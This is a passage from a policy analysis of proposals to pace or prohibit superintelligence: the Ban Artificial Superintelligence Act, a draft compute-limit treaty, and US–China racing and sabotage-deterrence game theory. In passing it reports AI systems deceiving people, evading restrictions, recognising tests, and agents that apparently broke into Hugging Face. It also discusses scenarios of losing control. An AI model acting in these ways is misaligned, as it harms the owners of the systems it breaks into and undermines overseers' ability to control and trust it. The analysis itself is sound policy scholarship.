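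Luuk supports this with a model of research. A researcher chooses which of many ideas to test. With probability *β*, which stands for intelligence, the choice is the best available idea. Otherwise it is random, and a share *r* of the ideas are any good. The chance of choosing a good one is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If one idea in ten is good, a superintelligent researcher with *β* = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and an ordinary one with *β* = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, making the first about 4.8 times as fast. However rare good ideas are, the advantage can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times, because each test takes equally long for both. In simulations of purely digital work, requiring permission for some steps cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

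The limit of nine follows from the assumption that intelligence only helps in choosing from a fixed list. A better researcher might also think of ideas that aren't on the list, or invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the delays limit digital work much less, and AI research is mostly digital. The approach also depends on access controls holding, but OpenAI's failed before the attack on Hugging Face.

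But Luuk is right that controls on access address the systems companies are already using, while a limit on future capability does not. The criticism applies far more to OpenAI's plan than to Amodei's. A perplexity limit restricts how intelligent a model may become, whereas the wait is a form of control because it lets a company build the model but restricts what the company may do with it.

### Whether a speed limit is enough

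People who want to ban superintelligence think pacing is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders says a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

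The worked example mostly supports Yoon. With a 90-day wait, models still become 6 to 16 times as capable in two years, and a 60-day wait would slow progress less. Supporters of pacing can answer that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that the fifth principle could stop a company altogether. Both answers are correct, but they depend on officials being willing to halt some of the world's richest companies on evidence that those companies will dispute.

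Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further. They argue that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to tell reliably what a model might do later, and that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. This is a serious objection to any plan that requires a model to pass a test, including the SAFE AI Act and OpenAI's limits. It is less of a problem for the wait, which delays all much stronger models, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them.

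Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and partly because of what AI could do for medicine and science. If he is right that people can build AI safely, a slower pace keeps most of the benefits and gives researchers time to fix the problems they find. If Westover and Sheffield are right that the tests can't be trusted, a slower pace helps only if researchers use the extra time to develop better tests.

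## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Supporters of prohibition want nobody to build superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it would be safe, whereas a speed limit on AI development would let companies reach it eventually. Since October 2025, supporters have produced a public statement with tens of thousands of signatures, a draft treaty and a bill in Congress. The three differ widely in which AI they would make illegal.

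### The argument for a ban

The usual argument has three premises:

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence and might succeed.
2. Nobody can show that people would be able to control it.
3. If people lost control, they might never get it back.

Supporters of a prohibition argue that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show that it is controllable. Much of the evidence that nobody yet knows how to control it comes from people at AI companies. OpenAI's leaders called making a superintelligence safe an open research question, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning one.

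The second premise is only that the builders of superintelligence can't rule out that it would escape control. This puts the burden of proof on them, as governments already do with nuclear power stations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that society routinely takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. The experts' estimates are guesses, but the argument also works with much lower ones.

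Critics reject different premises. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first, because they doubt that developers can succeed. President Trump dismisses the danger altogether. Zuckerberg in effect rejects the third, because his plan to "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system misbehaves only makes sense if people can recover from the first serious failure.

Amodei largely accepts the danger but opposes a ban. He disputes the argument's unstated premise that a ban would work and do less harm than the alternatives. OpenAI raised a similar objection in 2023, when it said that stopping superintelligence might require a global surveillance regime. The premise is the hardest one to defend, and supporters can't defend it without saying exactly what the ban would prohibit and who would enforce it.

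### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the Statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories included Prince Harry, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000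 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories don't all oppose AI. In its press release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute says it hopes AI tools will help people flourish and solve pressing problems. The statement is short and easy to sign because it leaves out difficult questions, so two supporters can disagree about whether to ban the next version of Claude.

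The first condition is not met today. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. It is less clear what would meet the condition, because the Statement does not say what percentage of scientists must agree or who would decide that they do. Researchers would also have to reach a consensus about a system that nobody could legally build. They could study weaker models, which already deceive people and evade restrictions, but success with those might not carry over to a far more capable one.

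The second condition gives the public a veto even over a safe superintelligence. People might reasonably refuse because they expect to lose their jobs, or because they don't want a few companies to own the most powerful technology. The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree. Americans could agree to superintelligence while most of the world, which would share the risk, objected.

### What the polls show

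*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that polling by the Statement's organisers found 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. The remaining 31% chose neither, so they can't be counted as supporting or opposing a ban.

The other figure comes from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence. He said in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) that Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, had found that about 70% of Americans favoured an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it.

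Both figures come from people who want a ban, and pollsters can change answers on an unfamiliar subject by how they describe it. Casar describes superintelligence as "an AI superweapon" that people couldn't switch off. Few people would support that, but a question that described it as a machine that might cure cancer would probably get a different answer. The polls are fairly good evidence that a ban isn't a fringe idea, but poor evidence of how many people would still want one if it took away the AI model they use at work, or if China didn't join. Polling is now harder because the US government calls every kind of AI "Super Intelligence".

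### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar wrote the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. They introduced it on 23 September, the date of the press release that says they "today introduced" it. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September, but the senator's own press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and on 14 September Casar said the text would be out within days. The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate.

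The bill would do five things:

- **Ban:** Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, permanently.
- **Pause:** Developers must stop work on advanced AI until a new regulator is running and has made rules.
- **Department:** A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
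- **Penalties:** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".
- **Diplomacy:** The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

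The length of the pause would depend on the people who run the new department, and the president would choose its head. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly by approving weak rules, while one who wanted no more AI at all could keep it going by not approving any rules.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

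The bill was still in committee in November. Like the other AI bills before Congress, it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### "Match" or "exceed"

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before it was published, also reported "exceeds", so the bill as introduced very probably uses the narrower wording. Both versions also cover any AI that could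 disempower humanity, even if its other abilities are narrow.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up government testing of advanced AI. According to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence by a combination of features, including the ability to work alone for long periods and perhaps to modify itself to get around human control. The table compares these definitions with the one in the Statement and applies each to Claude Fable 5.2, using the test results available in November 2026.

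| Source of definition | Standard | Breadth | Does Fable 5.2 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sponsors' early summary | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | Arguably yes |
| Sponsors' release of 23 September | Exceeds humans | Most domains | Depends on which humans |
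| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds humans, works alone for long periods, may modify itself to escape control | Most domains | Probably not |

Neither the summary nor the release specifies which humans an AI should be compared with. Fable 5.2's results on the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tasks suggest that it doesn't exceed skilled professionals in most domains. But most adults can't write a working program, read a chest X-ray or translate Portuguese, and today's best models probably do exceed them in most domains that involve only text and images. A court would have to choose between the average adult and the expert, and that choice matters much more than the change from "match" to "exceed".

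The bill's early wording would have banned AGI, and the later wording appears to allow it. This change also matters less than it seems, because the bill separately bans any system that can automate AI research, which an AGI could do.

### Whether the bill bans AI already in use

The bill prohibits superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's capacity to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

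Reason objects that existing models already have some of these traits and that the sponsors have admitted it. The sponsors' September release states that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

A company could contest the word "automate", since METR found that AI does little research at Anthropic entirely on its own. "Greatly accelerate" would be harder to contest, because a prosecutor could quote METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic and Anthropic's own declaration that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, although Anthropic based that declaration on future models.

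The trait of deceiving humans is broader still. If "capacity" means only that a system can deceive, the clause covers nearly every chatbot, since almost any of them can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. The clause covers far fewer systems if "capacity" means deceiving people against the operator's wishes, though it would still cover some of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have had to restrain.

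Prohibiting possession also goes further than regulating developers, because it covers anyone who has downloaded an open model with one of the six traits. Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk that they are breaking the law and go ahead anyway. This might include a programmer who had read the sponsors' press release.

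The bill's sponsors have only partly explained which AI systems would remain legal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide likewise says that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements may be true of weaker models, but neither explains why the best ones would remain legal.

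They may not be meant to. Casar said in September that the bill would "immediately halt" several dangerous capabilities, including AI developing new AI in place of humans. On this reading, Reason has described the bill's purpose, and a company could keep its product by removing the forbidden capability under the department's supervision. This might work for knowledge of viruses, but it would be much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming and running experiments. A model that couldn't help with it would be of little use to other programmers either.

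Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The law already does this in some cases, such as by making it a crime to possess a bomb. But a chemist can establish whether something is an explosive, and the law specifies which explosives it covers. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence could be challenged on that ground.

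In an interview released on 11 November, Casar later called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. Asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Common Dreams reports that he had earlier described recursive self-improvement as a critical target of that bill. But according to Reason, the term appears in it only once and is not defined, so a skinny bill would have to include a definition.

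### A draft international agreement

A national ban would stop only one country's developers. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Casar hopes it would take longer, because Chinese developers train their models partly on American ones. But he and the treaty's drafters agree that a lasting ban has to be international.

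Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to prohibit superintelligence in November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and check each other's compliance. Other countries would join over time.

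The agreement doesn't depend on recognising superintelligence. It limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that the agreement would prohibit repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is also a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed safety rules would begin to apply. The authors chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

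To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. (The H100 is an NVIDIA chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and the time needed to reach each limit is

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

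10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

The plan would work well against large secret projects but poorly against small ones. Someone with a small, legal cluster could pass the lower limit in a week without inspectors noticing, but would need two years to reach the upper one. Reaching the upper limit in a week would take about 1,600 chips, which are much harder to hide because of their cost and electricity use.

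As training methods improve, small projects can produce more capable models. If computing needs keep falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 10²⁶ today. The proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

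The restrictions on research into better training methods are the weakest part of the plan. They would be hard to enforce because a new method can fit on a few pages and its inventor may keep it secret, whereas a data centre can be detected by its electricity use. They would also limit what scientists may study and publish.

AI progress since November 2025 has made a prohibition harder to enforce. The plan called for a halt before AI could automate AI research. It was presented as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, with a warning that advances in AI could make it less effective. Existing models can now do much of that research. Inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, but not whether the old model is being used to answer customers' questions or to find a way around the limits.

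### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI and America's lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian government, though they think fewer than the present course does. They say the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist, and they propose introducing it in stages.

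The world could miss out on large benefits if the halt lasts for decades, as the authors think it might. Suppose a ban would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% by giving researchers time to solve alignment. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 640 million lives on average. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each year of delay would then mean 15 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, so the ban would save lives overall only if it lasted less than about 43 years. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the limit falls to about 11 years.

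This calculation counts only people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay, since extinction would prevent them from existing. However, people who think the extra time would barely reduce the risk should reject even a short ban. If the extra time lowered the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9%, the 43 years would fall to about five.

### Banning something before it exists

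If a law bans only superintelligence, nobody can measure whether a model violates it until the model exists. Suppose the law prohibits any model that outperforms the best people in more than 50 of 100 fields, and each new generation leads in about 20 more. A company with a legal model that leads in 40 fields could then train a successor that leads in 60, which would break the law. If superintelligence is as hard to control as supporters of the ban fear, the department might be unable to destroy the model as the law requires.

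To be safe, the law would have to forbid a company from training a successor to any model that leads in more than 30 fields. But such a model is plainly not superintelligent, and many of its possible successors would not be either. Any ban that takes effect in time must therefore prohibit some AI that falls short of superintelligence. Reason's complaint that the bill would punish people for what future AI might do applies to some extent to all such bans, including much better drafted ones.

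A prohibition based on dangerous traits targets the danger most closely, but it depends on tests that models may recognise and companies will dispute. A limit on computing power is much easier to check, but it prohibits some harmless models and gradually allows more capable ones. Sanders and Casar both compare their goal to nuclear arms control, which works partly because bombs need uranium or plutonium and few countries can produce either in secret. Controlling chips could work in a similar way only while building superintelligence takes a lot of them.

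The third choice is to ban the practice of letting AI build its successors without meaningful human involvement, which is roughly what Casar's skinny bill would do. An inspector inside the company could look for violations before the dangerous model existed, and most existing products would be unaffected. But the ban would block only the fastest route to superintelligence. A company could still legally build one if its human researchers kept making better models.

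## Rivalry between states

A country that limits or bans work on superintelligence binds only its own developers. The usual objection is that a rival will build it anyway, which would make the restraint pointless, and dangerous if the rival used its superintelligence to dominate everyone else. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. Even Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* in The Straits Times.

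### When racing pays

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The table gives illustrative scores for how well each country does, with the American score first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version, whoever builds superintelligence controls it. By racing, the US gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. Here the objection is correct, and only an agreement that each side can check and enforce would help.

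Now suppose that any race has a 20% chance of producing a system that nobody controls, which would give both countries a payoff of −10. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

If China holds back, the US now does better by holding back too, but if China races, the US still does slightly better by racing. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

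Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in loss of control. Racing alone beats mutual restraint only when 5 − 15*r* is more than 3, which means *r* is below about 13%. Above that, a country should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is more than

(1 − *r*) ÷ (14*r* − 1)

| Chance of losing control in a race | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | Racing is better whatever the rival does |
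| 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 8% |

Two officials could agree about China's intentions and the value of winning but still recommend opposite policies, because one puts the risk of losing control at 10% and the other at 50%. The 13% threshold comes from invented scores. If losing control meant extinction, and its harm were scored at 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 2%.

How bad it would be to lose to a rival also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Suppose defeat is as bad as the disaster itself, so that a country that holds back alone gets a payoff of −10. The confidence it needs that its rival will also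 hold back then rises from 44% to 90%, at a 20% risk of disaster.

The second game also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If the US joined a race that China had already started, and this raised the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 27%, the US would do better to stay out, even if China would build superintelligence anyway.

### How racing adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing adds risk in three ways: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could cause a war, and either side could lose control of what it builds. They expect a race to make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment, drawing money away from safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

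The least careful developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. A government might also attack early because it feared that a rival would soon use superintelligence to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence at these tasks. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

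The best argument for racing is that a country with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the best Chinese company could catch up in about six months, the lead is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. The argument also assumes that China would not attack first, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

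"Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" doesn't estimate how much risk a second racer adds, so it can't show that the increase is large enough to make staying out the better choice. A second country could reduce the risk by joining the race if it were more careful than the first and finished ahead of it. Anthropic makes the same argument for competing with other companies. The argument holds only if the careful racer stays careful under pressure, and OpenAI's 2025 decision to let itself relax its safety requirements if a competitor did suggests it might not.

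### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to prevent a race by making it unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. Their plan has three parts:

- **Deterrence:** If one state tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. The strategy calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
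- **Nonproliferation:** Governments keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.
- **Competitiveness:** Each country strengthens its economy and armed forces with AI. For the United States, this includes making more chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan.

Deterrence could work even if nobody worried about losing control. In the first game, a country that races alone gets a payoff of 5. If successful sabotage would leave it with 0, a 40% chance of sabotage succeeding lowers its expected payoff to 3, the same as under mutual restraint.

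But a state has to notice a project before it can sabotage it. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign spy would usually know less. Supporters can reply that a rival needs only a rough idea of what is happening, and that large data centres are hard to hide. That reply is good while progress depends on large data centres, but weaker if progress comes from a new training method that runs on existing computers.

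It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Recursive self-improvement is an obvious red line, but AI research is automated gradually. If the line were crossed when AI greatly accelerated AI research, Anthropic's announcement in November would have given China grounds to attack. Governments could agree on a more precise line, but they would then need much of the inspection that a treaty requires.

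The threat might not be believable either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. Suppose sabotage is certain to work and would restore a score of 3 to a country that would otherwise get 0, but nuclear war would lower its score by 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of causing a war is below about 3%. The 20% risk of losing control makes doing nothing worse, which raises the limit to about 5%.

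Supporters of sabotaging rival AI projects would start with small, deniable cyberattacks to keep the risk of war low. These might delay a project by only a few weeks, and a developer that expected them could spread its work over more sites. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

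The other two parts of the strategy also have problems. As training methods improve, dangerous actors will need fewer chips, so denying them chips will delay them less. And one country's efforts to be competitive may look to another like the start of a race.

### What China says it wants

The Chinese government's public statements emphasise using AI and keeping it under control. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not set a target for superintelligence.

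President Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI's development should remain "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Earlier that year, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported.

This doesn't mean China wants to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on the country's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered recent American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These could include some of the systems Amodei worries about most. Gao is an adviser, however, and his view is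 not government policy.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the AI race, as finding that American-linked actors constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. They point out that technology companies do much of the lobbying and have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

Public evidence suggests that China's policy is aimed at applications of AI, but it can't rule out a secret project. Alibaba says it is trying to build superintelligence, so the Chinese government could also get the technology without making it a national goal. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

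American statements sound more like those of a country in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China is still mainly interested in applications, these statements could persuade it to start racing the United States.

### The incident hotline

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for China and the United States to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out export controls on chips. Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Washington later that week to set up the system, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

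The White House fact sheet calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both countries had agreed to use that term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the fact sheet beside the Chinese version, which uses "AI" throughout. Neither version commits either country to limiting what it builds.

A hotline could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The US could use the hotline to explain quickly, though China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Over time, honest reports could also bring the two governments' estimates of the risk of losing control closer together, which matters a great deal in the second game.

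The details are unsettled. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude many of the early failures that the other side could learn most from.

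The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. Neither government has published rules or a way to verify compliance. As Bessent described it, the agreement might allow a commander to approve a whole campaign and leave every strike to AI.

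### Chips and the United Nations

Export controls are meant to slow China down, so that the United States would give up less by restraining itself while China raced. Amodei therefore wants to keep them while seeking agreement with China on safety, the third step of his plan for pacing AI. But Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, and it has little reason to accept a joint limit on the pace of AI development that would keep it behind the United States.

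Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

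The best chip that China can buy under licence is NVIDIA's H200. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is developing its own chips, though he thinks those are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, export controls will give the United States less time than it expects. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best.

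The two governments also disagree about international institutions. Xi wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

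This position rules out the international inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023, at least while Trump is president, but still allows agreements between Washington and Beijing. The draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence would begin with those two governments. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in America's lead, so a Chinese breakthrough could make even the present discussions harder.
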